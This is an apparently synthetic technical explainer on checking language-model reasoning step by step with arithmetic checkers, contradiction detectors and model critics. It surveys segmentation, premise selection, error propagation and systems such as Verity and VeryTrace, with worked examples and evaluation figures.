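# Checking reasoning step by step with arithmetic checkers, contradiction detectors and language-model critics combined

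## What a critic ensemble is and what it judges

A critic ensemble is a group of checkers that judge a written argument one step at a time and combine their verdicts into one. An arithmetic checker is ordinary code that extracts the calculations from a step and redoes them. A contradiction detector is either a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, or a logic solver, which decides whether formal statements are consistent and what follows from them. A critic is a language model prompted or trained to find errors in a step.

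The arguments mostly come from language models as well. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought, and a checker can examine that reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the available methods, point out that a right answer does not imply that the reasoning before it was right. Outside a benchmark, there is no answer key to mark the final answer against. Developers also use verdicts on steps to pick the best of several attempted solutions and as a reward signal when they train new models, so a checker's mistakes can affect which solution is chosen and what new models learn.

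### Steps, premises and verdicts

A step is one claim in a written argument, together with the inference that should support it. The claim can be true even if the inference is bad, and it can be false even if the inference is valid, because the inference may start from something false. A chain is the ordered list of steps from the question to the final answer. A premise is anything a step relies on, either a fact from the question or an earlier step.

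A checker can pass a step, flag it, or abstain if it cannot judge the step. For example, code that recomputes sums has nothing to check in a sentence without sums. If it records a pass there, the log will contain a check that never happened. The checkers in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), a paper about language models that check their own reasoning, return only 0 or 1, so they must give even a sentence with no calculation one of those scores for mathematical accuracy. The people who annotated steps for the same paper could answer that they were unable to evaluate a step's overall correctness, and there seems to be little reason to deny a program that option.

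### Five questions about a step

"Is this step correct?" bundles together several questions, and they call for different evidence.

An arithmetic checker judges only whether the calculation in a step is correct. It can do this from the step alone, by redoing the calculation. If a solver multiplies correctly where the problem called for addition, the checker should still pass the step.

Whether a step agrees with the earlier steps is a different question from whether it follows from them. People often confuse the two, but following is a much stronger requirement. In a calculation about ticket prices, a checker that looks only for contradictions will accept the step "Mr. Benson likes jazz", because it is consistent with every earlier step even though it follows from none of them.

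Critics judge whether a step is factually true and whether it is relevant. Checking its truth requires information from outside the reasoning chain. If a step gives Einstein's birth year as 1789, a checker needs a document with the right year, 1879, or needs to know it already. A step is irrelevant if it doesn't help answer the question, even if it is true and correctly derived.

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the research literature under four headings, and the five questions fit under three of them. "Validity" covers whether a step calculates correctly, agrees with earlier steps and follows from them. The survey found a strict usage, which requires earlier steps to entail the step, and a lax one, which requires only that they not contradict it. Two papers reporting results on validity may therefore have measured different things. "Factuality" covers whether a step is true, judged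 against either the question or the outside world. "Utility" is roughly relevance, meaning whether the step helps to reach the correct answer. The fourth heading, "coherence", covers whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. If a chain continues with "add 42 to 16" and no earlier step has explained where the 42 came from, the step is incoherent, even if a reader could work the number out from the question. Judgements of coherence are partly subjective, because people disagree about how much an argument may leave unsaid.

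A step can fail in several ways at once. It can also be wrong only because it reasons correctly from a wrong number in an earlier step. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish direct errors, where the premises are fine and the reasoning is bad, from accumulated errors, where the reasoning is fine and a premise is bad. Whoever measures a checker has to decide whether it should flag only the step with the original error or also the later steps that rely on it. Either policy is defensible, but they produce very different error counts.

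In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, fewer than 2% of the errors that annotators marked fell outside the categories of relevance, arithmetic and consistency. The annotators' consistency category was broader than the automatic check for it. Annotators were also told to consider whether a step's conclusion follows from its assumptions, while the automatic checker is prompted only to look for contradictions between the new step and earlier ones. A step whose conclusion does not follow therefore falls within the annotators' categories but may still pass all three automatic checks.

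### The concert tickets

The same paper opens with a small example that packs several of these defects into six lines. (Its experiments, which use the checkers to choose among sampled solutions, are a separate matter.) A concert ticket costs $40. Mr. Doe buys 10. Mr. Benson buys 12 and gets 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth. How much does Mr. Benson pay? The right answer is $476, for ten tickets at $40 and two at $38. The solution runs, in slightly shortened form:

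1. Mr. Doe paid 10 × $40 = $400.
2. Before the discount, Mr. Benson's tickets came to 12 × $40 = $480.
3. The discount was 2 × ($40 − $38) = $4, or $2 per ticket.
4. So the discount was $0.02 per ticket.
5. After the discount, Mr. Benson paid $480 − 2 × $2 = $478.
6. Therefore Mr. Benson paid $476.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* labels step 1 of this reasoning chain irrelevant, step 4 inconsistent and step 5 mathematically inaccurate. Anyone who marks only the last line will still give the chain full marks.

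Step 5 is the easiest to check because this doesn't require understanding tickets or discounts. An arithmetic checker extracts the left-hand side, calculates 476, compares it with the 478 on the right and flags the step.

The same checker should pass step 1, because 10 × 40 is 400. A contradiction detector should pass it too, since nothing in the question conflicts with it. Only a checker that takes into account what the question asks can detect that Mr. Doe's bill has no bearing on Mr. Benson's, and in practice that means a critic. The person building the ensemble decides whether step 1 counts as an error. A critic that flags it is mistaken if "wrong" means false or unsupported, but correct if "wrong" also covers steps that don't help answer the question.

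Step 4 contains no calculation, so the arithmetic checker abstains. The step's discount of two cents contradicts step 3, which put the discount at $2 per ticket. A contradiction detector should find this, and a critic might too. The contradiction alone doesn't show which figure is wrong, and finding out requires going back to the question and calculating 5% of $40.

Step 6 is true, but it contradicts step 5, which gave the total as $478. A contradiction detector that compares each new step with the earlier ones, as the paper's consistency checker does, will flag the later of two conflicting statements, so here it will flag the correct step. A contradiction alone does not show which statement is wrong, and the order of the steps is a poor guide.

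An ensemble can do better, at least in this case. The arithmetic checker has already flagged step 5 on grounds unrelated to step 6, so the two verdicts together suggest that step 5 is the one in error. Neither checker alone could have supported that conclusion. The contradiction detector would have flagged the wrong line, and the arithmetic checker gave no verdict on the final answer because it found no sum in step 6.

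Whether step 6 is valid depends on its premises. The word "therefore" suggests that it rests on step 5, but it does not follow from step 5. Steps 2 and 3 do support it, since $480 less $4 is $476. A checker given steps 2 and 3 as the premises would be correct to pass step 6, and one given only step 5 would be correct to flag it.

A strict judge could object even to step 3, which has no label, because it uses $38 without deriving it. A reader can get that figure by taking 5% off $40, but the solution never shows this calculation. The arithmetic checker will still pass 2 × ($40 − $38) = $4. It would also pass 2 × ($40 − $36) = $8, where the arithmetic is correct but the discount is wrong.

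### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Measuring how good a checker is requires a set of steps that people have already labelled as correct or wrong, and a count of the checker's verdicts on them. As an invented example, suppose a checker goes through 200 labelled steps, 20 of them wrong.

| | Flag | Pass | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct steps | 6 | 132 | 42 | 180 |
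| All steps | 15 | 135 | 50 | 200 |

A false alarm is a correct step that the checker flags, and there are 6. A miss is a wrong step that it does not flag. There are 11 misses, because the checker passed 3 wrong steps and abstained on 8 others, and abstaining also lets a wrong step through.

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, here 9 out of 15, or 60%. Coverage is the share of steps, or of errors, that the checker can judge. This one judged 150 of the 200 steps (75%) but only 12 of the 20 errors (60%). A checker can cover most steps but few errors if the steps it can judge rarely contain errors.

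These counts can make the checker look better or worse, depending on which rates are reported. The checker catches 75% of the errors it judges (9 of 12) but 45% of all errors (9 of 20). It raises a false alarm on only about 3% of correct steps, yet 40% of its flags are false alarms, and that share rises as errors become rarer. A checker that flags one blatant error and abstains on everything else has a precision of 100%, so precision is of little use to a buyer without coverage.

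### A working system: Verity

Enforce's *Verity*, an open-source tool released in May 2026, combines nearly all of these components in one program. Enforce is a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, and built the tool for people who run language models on their own computers. The user asks a model a question, then types a command to have the answer checked. The documentation calls this model the worker. Verity has the parts of a critic ensemble, but it judges whole answers rather than separate reasoning steps.

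Two critics, both smaller language models, review the worker's answer. Each returns a verdict, a severity, a list of concerns and suggested fixes. An NLI model with 0.4 billion parameters pairs each factual claim in the answer with the earlier context and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A plain-code recomputation pass extracts arithmetic and unit conversions and evaluates them again. Enforce reports that these checks together take three to five seconds on a 2021 desktop computer with two graphics cards.

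Two further checks are optional and slower. The resampling check sends the worker the same question two or five more times, with some randomness in the output, and compares the new answers with the original. The perplexity check uses the probability the model assigned to each word of the answer and marks passages where those probabilities were low. With both switched on, a run takes about 20 or 40 seconds, depending on the number of samples.

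A set of rules then turns the results into one overall verdict: pass, warn, fail or error. Verity also produces a separate table of disputes, which lists concerns that only one of the two critics raised. The user sees these even when the overall verdict is pass. This is sensible, since a single verdict would hide a correct objection raised by only one critic. But the table covers only the two critics, so it omits disagreements between different kinds of checker, such as when the NLI model flags something that neither critic flagged.

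Enforce argues for combining different kinds of checkers because of shared errors, the mistakes that two checkers make on the same step more often than chance would produce. Language models with similar training data tend to be wrong about the same things, so two that agree may well both be wrong. The NLI model was trained on examples of entailment, not on people's preferences for helpful answers, and the recomputation pass involves no training. Enforce concludes that when two different kinds of checkers object to the same flaw, the objection deserves a lot of weight.

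This is plausible given how the parts work, but the repository's documentation reports no false-alarm or miss rate for Verity or any of its checks. It credits the recomputation pass with "100% precision when it fires" but gives no test to support this. The pass may well be infallible at comparing two numbers, but it could extract the wrong numbers from a sentence. For example, a careless parser could read "$4 ($2 per ticket)" as a multiplication and flag a correct line. The precision claim also doesn't cover how many errors the pass misses.

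The choice of critics also did not fit the argument well. In mid-May 2026 the documentation recommended small critics from different vendors, but the two it listed were both IBM Granite models, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. This may have been temporary. An unsigned AI Beat article (2026) reports that version 0.3.0, dated 24 May, paired a newer Granite model with a small one from Mistral.

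Enforce lists several other limits. If the worker and both critics learned the same mistake in training, they will confidently agree on it. Mixing model families makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Resampling reveals uncertainty but not confident error, because the new answers come from the same model. Everything runs offline, so Verity cannot check a claim about recent events unless the worker fetches a page. Without earlier context, the NLI model has no premise to compare a claim with and produces no signal. None of the four overall verdicts shows when this has happened, so a user cannot tell from "pass" alone whether the NLI model had a premise to use.

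Enforce tried using the NLI model to compare the statements within an answer with one another, but left that comparison off by default. In the concert-ticket solution, Verity's recomputation pass should catch the false sum in step 5, but the two language models would have to catch the contradictions between $2 and $0.02 and between $478 and $476.

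## Splitting the reasoning into steps and assigning each to a checker

Before any checker can run, a program has to split the prose into steps, identify what each step relies on, decide how to treat steps that build on a mistake, and pick a checker for each step. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook because the checkers still work properly, but on the wrong material. For example, a critic given the wrong premises may flag a good step, and an arithmetic checker will miss an incorrect sum that was never sent to it.

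### Cutting the text into claims

Most systems start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper on using several models to review long reasoning. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of dividing up reasoning and finds no consensus on what counts as a step. Blank lines are popular because they are easy to find and splitting at them leaves the text unchanged.

Paragraph breaks often divide the reasoning in the wrong place. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a common case in which a model explains what it is about to do in one paragraph and writes the equation in the next, so splitting at the break cuts one inference in two. If the equation goes to an arithmetic checker and the explanation to a critic, neither can check whether the equation matches the explanation.

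The opposite fault is a paragraph that holds several claims. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted paragraphs by the kind of reasoning in them and found that 82.2% contained one kind and about 16% contained two. On a sample of 100 chains, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of pieces with only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the average number of pieces per chain from about 112 to 182. A paragraph with only one kind of reasoning can still hold several claims, such as ten sums in a paragraph of pure calculation.

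A language model can do the splitting instead. *Reasoning Jury* warns that the cuts then change from run to run, and that the model may alter the text while dividing it. The second problem is more serious for a checker, because if the splitting model corrects a wrong digit, every checker will pass a step that the solver never wrote. A builder can easily guard against this by joining the pieces back together and comparing the result with the original.

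An intermediate option is to tune the splitting rules to one model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits at phrases that a particular model tends to use when it moves to a new step, then merges very short pieces. On 545 chains answering graduate-level science questions, 91.5% of the pieces matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, 8.4% were too coarse and almost none were too fine. Because the comparison was with another model's splits rather than people's, it shows agreement more than correctness. The phrase list also has to be rebuilt for each model. Even a simple rule can behave differently across models. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), splitting at blank lines with a cap of eight pieces led to the exclusion of 0% to 14% of chains, depending on which of four models wrote them.

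Anyone who controls the solver can ask it to mark its steps. The prompt in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) requires each step to begin with the word "Step". *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses a much more detailed format, in which the model writes each step as a record with an identifier, fewer than five premises, a single conclusion and the rule of inference. This format gives the checker both the step boundaries and the premises of each step, but it relies on the model being checked to identify them correctly.

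A step may need to be split further if it contains several claims. Step 3 of the concert-ticket solution reads "The discount was 2 × ($40 − $38) = $4, or $2 per ticket." It makes at least four claims: that two tickets qualify, that a discounted ticket costs $38, that the discount comes to $4, and that this is $2 per ticket. If the whole line received one verdict, a flag wouldn't show which claim had failed.

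Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, divided each step into single claims and asked a model three times whether each claim was correct, allowing only a yes or a no. The model saw the question and the claims that had already passed, and the check stopped at the first failure. They tested this method on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. On the olympiad problems, the model Qwen2.5-32B located 55.8% of the errors this way, compared with 25.3% when it read whole solutions, with a vote over eight attempts.

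The price was a large rise in false alarms. The same model had recognised 95.9% of the correct olympiad solutions when it read them whole, and it recognised only 69.3% claim by claim. Llama-3.3-70B gained nothing on average, with a combined score of 58.0 under both methods. (For Qwen2.5-32B the size of the overall gain is unclear. The paper's main results give the yes-or-no version 69.0, while its comparison of variants gives that version 61.4 and assigns the 69.0 to one that writes out its reasoning for every claim. Both are well above the 49.3 for whole solutions.)

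If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, independently each time, a correct solution with 20 claims passes without a false alarm only about 67% of the time. Halving the size of the pieces roughly doubles the number of chances for a false alarm, so splitting more finely helps only if the checker becomes more reliable on the smaller pieces.

### Finding what each step relies on

The argument for showing a checker less text goes back to *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023). They first asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to judge whether entire chains of reasoning were correct. From each of six datasets, they took 50 chains that people had judged valid and 50 that contained mistakes. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model recognised 97% of the valid chains but only 7% of the flawed ones. Its average accuracy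 was 52%, about chance, because it answered "Correct" to nearly everything.

Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material was making the checker less accurate. They had the solver number every fact in the question and begin each step with the numbers of the statements it used. The checker then received only one step at a time, with the premises that step cited. It now recognised 85% of the valid reasoning and 54% of the flawed reasoning, for an average of 69%.

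This result, often cited as proof that narrow premises help, also depended on a worked example in the prompt. The two together averaged 69%, compared with 53% for narrow premises without the example and 57% for a step-by-step check that had an example but kept every earlier statement in view. The method still caught only 6% of the flawed reasoning on a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, where each step depends on all the steps before it.

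Two of the paper's examples show how the choice of premises can mislead a checker. In one, a solver correctly calculates April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but cites only the statement containing 0.35. The checker rejects the step, as the rules require, though the only error is the incomplete citation. In the other, a question asks how many pennies Melanie has, and the solver converts her ten quarters into 250 pennies. The checker misses this misreading of "pennies" because the multiplication is correct and the cited premise does mention ten quarters.

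Discarding the chains that failed the check slightly lowered final-answer accuracy, partly because some rejected chains had correct answers but faulty citations. *SymStep* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the same model makes and checks each claim, so it can miss its own errors.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, dropped the requirement that the solver cite its premises. Their method, PARC, uses a separate model call to find the premises in an ordinary reasoning chain. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but no longer enough if any member is removed. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it turns the chain into a graph.

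To find the premises of a step, a model can read everything so far and list them all at once, or it can take each earlier step in turn and decide whether the new step depends on it. On solutions to grade-school problems that reached the right answer, GPT-4o found 93.7% of the true premises by listing them at once, and 89.4% of the steps it listed were real premises. Going pair by pair, it found 99.0%, but only 75.3% of the steps it picked were real premises, because it tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly. The pairwise method also needs more calls to the model, 1,770 for a chain of 60 steps compared with 60 for listing.

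Mukherjee and colleagues care more about missing premises than extra ones because, logically, a step may be impossible to verify if a premise is missing but stays verifiable if there is an extra one. However, Ling and colleagues' results suggest that a lot of extra text makes a model worse at judging steps, so a builder should probably tolerate one or two extra premises but not the whole chain.

Once PARC has each step's premises, it judges the step in stages. A model checks the step on its own for mathematical errors, then checks whether it is logically consistent with its premises. Finally, a program traces the links between steps and marks any otherwise correct step with a faulty premise as an accumulation error. On the grade-school problems, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 71.4% to 81.9%, and that of GPT-4o from 68.5% to 79.8%. Both models are old by now, so the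 absolute figures are dated.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the narrower context. In the comparison condition, the model was given the full chain and had to choose among all the error labels in a single prompt. PARC splits the task into separate questions and leaves accumulation errors to a program that needs no judgement. Detection of accumulation errors also improved the most. On grade-school solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13.2% of accumulation errors with the full chain and 44.9% with PARC. For errors that originated in the step itself, the rate rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%, which is perhaps a fairer guide to what narrow premises contribute.

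False alarms rose here as well. On competition problems whose solutions reached the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. The small Llama 3.1 8B fell much further, from 91.9% to 65.4%, on grade-school solutions that reached the right answer, and its overall average on competition problems got worse. It may be better to give a weak critic the whole chain of reasoning.

The labels behind these figures came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the data by hand and disagreed with 4 of 71 premise annotations and 5 of 71 error annotations. The checkers also did much better on errors the researchers had planted than on natural ones. GPT-4o with PARC scored 86.7% on grade-school chains with planted errors and 65.2% on those with natural errors, so testing premise selection on planted errors will overstate how well it works.

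A step sometimes needs a premise that appears nowhere in the chain. Ling and colleagues let their checker use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. *VeriCoT* (2025) handles missing premises more explicitly. If a logic solver finds that a step neither follows from the earlier statements nor contradicts them, a language model proposes premises from the question, supporting documents or common sense. The solver keeps those that are consistent with what the chain has already established. For step 3 of the ticket problem, the missing premise is that 5% off $40 leaves $38.

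Consistency is a weak test of an unstated premise. If the solution had used $36, a model could have supplied the premise "a discounted ticket costs $36". A logic solver would reject this only if the 5% rule were already encoded in a form it could calculate with. Supplied premises should therefore go into the list as separate claims for the other checkers to examine.

### Steps that rest on an earlier mistake

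Suppose Mr. Benson's bill had gone like this instead:

- A. 12 × $40 = $470.
- B. So the full price is $470.
- C. Taking off the $4 discount leaves $466.

Line A is wrong because the product is 480. Line B repeats the wrong figure, and line C subtracts correctly from it. Researchers label B and C in at least four incompatible ways.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step, so it doesn't have to label later steps. Mukherjee and colleagues keep those steps and give them a separate label. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) counts any step that depends on an error as unsound. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as correct if it only repeats an earlier error, but as wrong if it uses that error to move the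 argument forward. The wrong step is then assigned the same error type as the original.

| Labelling rule | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | Wrong | Discarded | Discarded |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Wrong | Accumulation error | Accumulation error |
| You and colleagues | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |
| *AudioProcessBench* | Wrong | Correct | Wrong, with A's error type |

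Other datasets use different rules. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, a repeated false claim is still an error, so line B would be wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, does not automatically mark a step wrong because an earlier one was.

An arithmetic checker will pass line C under any of these rules, because 470 − 4 is 466. If the test set counts C as wrong, the checker will be marked as missing an error even though it checked the subtraction correctly. The simplest remedy is to record, for each step, both whether its own inference holds and whether all its premises do. Someone repairing the solution can then use the record to find line A, and someone deciding whether to trust the $466 can use it to see that the figure depends on line A.

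Labellers can disagree even about which step is the first wrong one. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step without a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of steps that the LeanPRM checker flagged earlier than ProcessBench's label rose from 158 to 379 over about 800 updates. At least part of that rise probably came from the checker learning LeanPRM's rule. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) doesn't count an unsupported but plausible claim as false. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) records the first fatal error separately from defects that don't invalidate the proof.

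Solvers also make some mistakes that they later correct. *OPV* (2025) instructs its checker to allow for steps that look wrong at first, such as an invalid root that the solver goes on to dismiss. A checker that sees only a step and its premises can't follow that instruction, because the correction comes later in the chain.

ARES (You et al.) is the most developed attempt to stop an early error from misleading the checker later in the chain. It judges each claim using only the claims it has already found sound. The checker is a language model that returns a probability that the premises entail the claim, rather than a definite yes or no, so ARES runs through the chain many times. In each run it keeps a claim as a premise with that probability, and it then averages each claim's probabilities over all the runs.

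If line A scores 0.1, it will be among the premises in about one run in ten. Line C can score well only in those runs, so its average will also be near 0.1. A checker that always receives all the earlier lines would have no basis for giving C less than a full score.

For a chain with *m* derived claims, N ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²) runs keep every average within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten claims, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 265 runs. Reusing earlier answers cut the work to between 3% and 31% of the theoretical amount. You et al. call this a guarantee of soundness, but it guarantees only that each average is close to what the entailment model would give after endless runs, even if that model is wrong about line A.

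The researchers tested ARES on four datasets with two models. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. ARES did best on ClaimTrees, a synthetic set of chains that apply rules such as "from AZ, derive DG". The researchers removed one rule and counted every step from that point on as unsound. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.903 and the next-best method scored 0.628. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or above, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

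On ordinary reasoning, ARES performed almost the same as other methods. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.640 on PRMBench, against 0.643 for a model that judged the whole chain at once. On DeltaBench it scored 0.708, against 0.699 for a method that checked each claim using all earlier claims as premises. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it trailed on both benchmarks. The paper reports ARES as best in five of eight settings, but by average macro-F1 it leads in four.

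The ClaimTrees result partly reflects how the dataset is labeled. A checker designed to accept a valid step after a false one is always marked wrong for doing so. You et al. note that natural datasets contain less error propagation and don't always label it, which would explain why ARES gains so little on them. ARES suits long chains if the user wants everything downstream of an error flagged. It needs the claims already separated, and it can't find an error inside one.

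*LogicTrack* (2026) applies a similar principle with a logic solver, so that later steps can use only verified conclusions. In both designs, if the checker wrongly rejects a good step, the steps that depend on it lose a premise and may be wrongly rejected too. ARES reduces this risk by keeping doubtful claims in some of its runs.

### Choosing the checker

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits reasoning into sentences. A language model labels each sentence by its role, such as recalling a fact, calculating or checking earlier work, and decides whether it contains anything to check. Sentences like "Let us consider this approach" don't, so the pipeline drops them. PARC's method then finds the premises of the remaining steps. A web-search tool checks the facts in those steps, and the solver Z3 tests whether each conclusion follows from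 its premises.

If the search finds no sources, or finds conflicting ones, the pipeline flags a factual error so that it misses as few errors as possible. That may suit a tool whose users review every flag. In an ensemble, it would be better for the pipeline to abstain, because an empty search result is weak evidence about whether a claim is true, and the component that combines the verdicts can't distinguish such a flag from a real refutation.

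Choosing automatically among checkers is difficult. *SymbolLKG* (2026) tested a language model that picks one of three logic solvers for each problem, and it made the intended choice in 86% of 500 cases. It was right every time on two of the five datasets, but the overall figure implies only about 53% on the hardest one. Some of its success also came from cues in the wording, such as a question that offers "true, false, or uncertain" as answers. The test used complete problems from known datasets, and a single step in the middle of a chain seldom has such a cue.

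A step can also need more than one checker. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) leaves calculation errors off the list of errors its critic looks for, since code can often handle them. This makes sense as long as the code can read the calculation. If the code abstains because the sum is written in words, and the critic isn't instructed to check it, the sum goes unchecked. It is also a mistake to send every line with an equals sign to the arithmetic checker alone, because that checker can't determine whether the problem called for the calculation. It is safer to have every checker judge whatever parts of a step it can, and to have a critic check any calculation on which the code abstains.

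### VeryTrace: all four preparations in one system

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does all of this, and reports more than most papers about the effect of each part. The solver is prompted to write small numbered steps with their premises. The system translates this chain of reasoning into something like a short computer program, runs what it can, and has a language model audit the rest.

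The translation takes two stages. First, a model reads only the question and writes down the facts, the standing assumptions, the conditions that must hold throughout or at the end, and the goal. It doesn't see the reasoning. The purpose is to stop it from adjusting the problem to fit the solution, for example by leaving out a condition that the solver ignored. A second call then receives the question, this extracted context and the reasoning, and turns each step into one of four types:

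- COMPUTE, an assignment that a program can execute, with the value the solver claims for it
- ASSUME, a premise from the context
- DEDUCE, an inference that names its premises and its rule
- CONCLUDE, the final answer.

The separation is only partial, because the prompt for the second call instructs the model to add any further assumptions and conditions it finds in the reasoning. If the solver assumes without justification that an unknown is a whole number, that assumption can therefore enter the context, where the audit of an ASSUME step checks only whether it is consistent with the problem.

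The type of each step determines its checker. Step 5 of the ticket solution would become a COMPUTE step such as *paid = 480 − 2 × 2*, with a claimed value of 478, which the program rejects. For a DEDUCE step, a model receives the premises, the rule and the claim, and judges whether the claim follows. Code also confirms that every premise refers to an earlier statement, and tests the conditions that the translation could express as formulas. Another audit assumes that all the claims are valid and checks whether the final answer follows from them. Any failed check rejects the chain, and the solver gets an error report and tries again, up to five times.

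Step 3, with its underived $38, would probably still run, so any objection to it would have to come from the audits.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system with three solvers on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students; 300 tasks in which a robot has to cross a grid; and CLUTRR's questions about how two people in a story are related. The table gives the percentage solved by the unaided solver, by the better of two rival checking methods (one of them Ling and colleagues'), and by VeryTrace.

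| Solver | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 / 6.7 / 26.7 | 8.7 / 13.7 / 36.3 | 36.7 / 44.0 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 53.3 / 73.3 / 80.0 | 40.0 / 50.0 / 78.0 | 27.0 / 41.0 / 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 83.3 / 86.7 / 90.0 | 60.3 / 70.0 / 89.3 | 36.0 / 70.3 / 70.0 |

The largest gains are the hardest to interpret because VeryTrace always used the Thinking model for its translations and audits, so the two weaker solvers received error reports from a stronger model. In the bottom row the same model does everything, so the comparison is fairer. There VeryTrace had a large lead on planning, at 89.3% against 70.0% for the best rival. The rival was slightly ahead on CLUTRR, and the difference on AIME was a single problem.

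The CLUTRR sample may also be smaller than the 1,048-question test set the paper describes. Every CLUTRR percentage in the main results is a multiple of 1/300, and a figure such as 36.67% cannot come from 1,048 answers.

To test the two-stage translation, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with a single call that received the question and the reasoning together. Accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, which is again a difference of one problem. On 150 small planning tasks it fell from 94.7% to 88.4%, while on 150 CLUTRR stories it rose from 69.3% to 70.7%. Translating the question without showing the reasoning probably helps when a problem states explicit conditions that a translator might lose. The planning result supports this, but the other two differences are too small to be informative.

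The translation can go wrong in either version. On 400 large planning tasks, a model rated how faithful each translation was to the original reasoning, from 1 to 10. Translations that led to a correct verdict averaged 7.72, and those that led to a wrong one averaged 7.55. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that better translation leads to better checking. But the gap is so small that it could equally mean the ratings don't reflect the translation mistakes that cause wrong verdicts.

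The share of checks done by code depended heavily on the dataset. Code handled 80.7% of the calculation checks on AIME but 2.8% on CLUTRR. Conditions were harder to turn into formulas, and code handled 10.8% of those checks on AIME and 0.8% on CLUTRR. Zhong and colleagues then built a version that replaced the executed calculations and coded condition tests with model audits. The next table compares this version with the original, using the Thinking model for both.

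| Problems | Calculation checks done by code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy with audits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Planning, small | 62.3% | 98% | 99% |
| Planning, medium | 66.0% | 91% | 84% |
| Planning, large | 71.2% | 82% | 77% |
| CLUTRR | 2.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

On AIME, the version with code solved 27 problems and the audits-only version solved 25, the same as the solver with no checking. A difference of two problems is only weak evidence that code helps. On the 300 planning tasks, 100 at each of three sizes, the version with code solved 271 and the audits-only version solved 260. Some of that gap may be noise, because the same full system solved 268 in the main experiment. The results fit the idea that executed calculations help on longer problems, but confirming this needs a larger test.

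All these figures measure final answers after several rounds of repair, and a solver that gets five more attempts might improve even with mediocre feedback. Only one experiment tests the checker itself, on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. At those rates, checking 1,000 solutions, 100 of them flawed, would produce about 90 justified rejections and 103 false alarms. The rates are for whole solutions, so they don't show how often VeryTrace identified the faulty step, and the problems are the easiest in the benchmark.

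## Checking the arithmetic

Computers can easily recompute a calculation. Most of an arithmetic checker's work is finding the calculations in ordinary prose and deciding which ones are meant as claims, and most of its mistakes probably occur in those two steps.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a checker for symbolic mathematics that works in five stages:

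1. Find the equations. Regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a given shape, pick out each completed mathematical expression.
2. Split the chained equalities. The line *a* = *b* = *c* becomes two claims, *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*.
3. Filter out definitions and conditions. An equation with a single symbol on one side, such as *x* = θ/*A*, probably defines that symbol. An equation with different variables on its two sides, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, is probably a condition to be solved.
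4. Evaluate both sides. If there are variables, the code substitutes sampled values for them and computes both sides at those values.
5. Compare the results within a tolerance and return one of four outcomes: holds, fails, not evaluable or timeout.

In an ensemble, "holds" is a pass and "fails" is a flag. The other two outcomes are abstentions.

Step 5 of the concert-ticket solution, "$480 − 2 × $2 = $478", has one equals sign and no variables, so the code has nothing to split or filter. It drops the dollar signs and gets 476 on the left and 478 on the right. The gap is about 0.4% of 476, so the step fails only if the checker's tolerance is smaller than that. A checker that allowed 1% would pass it.

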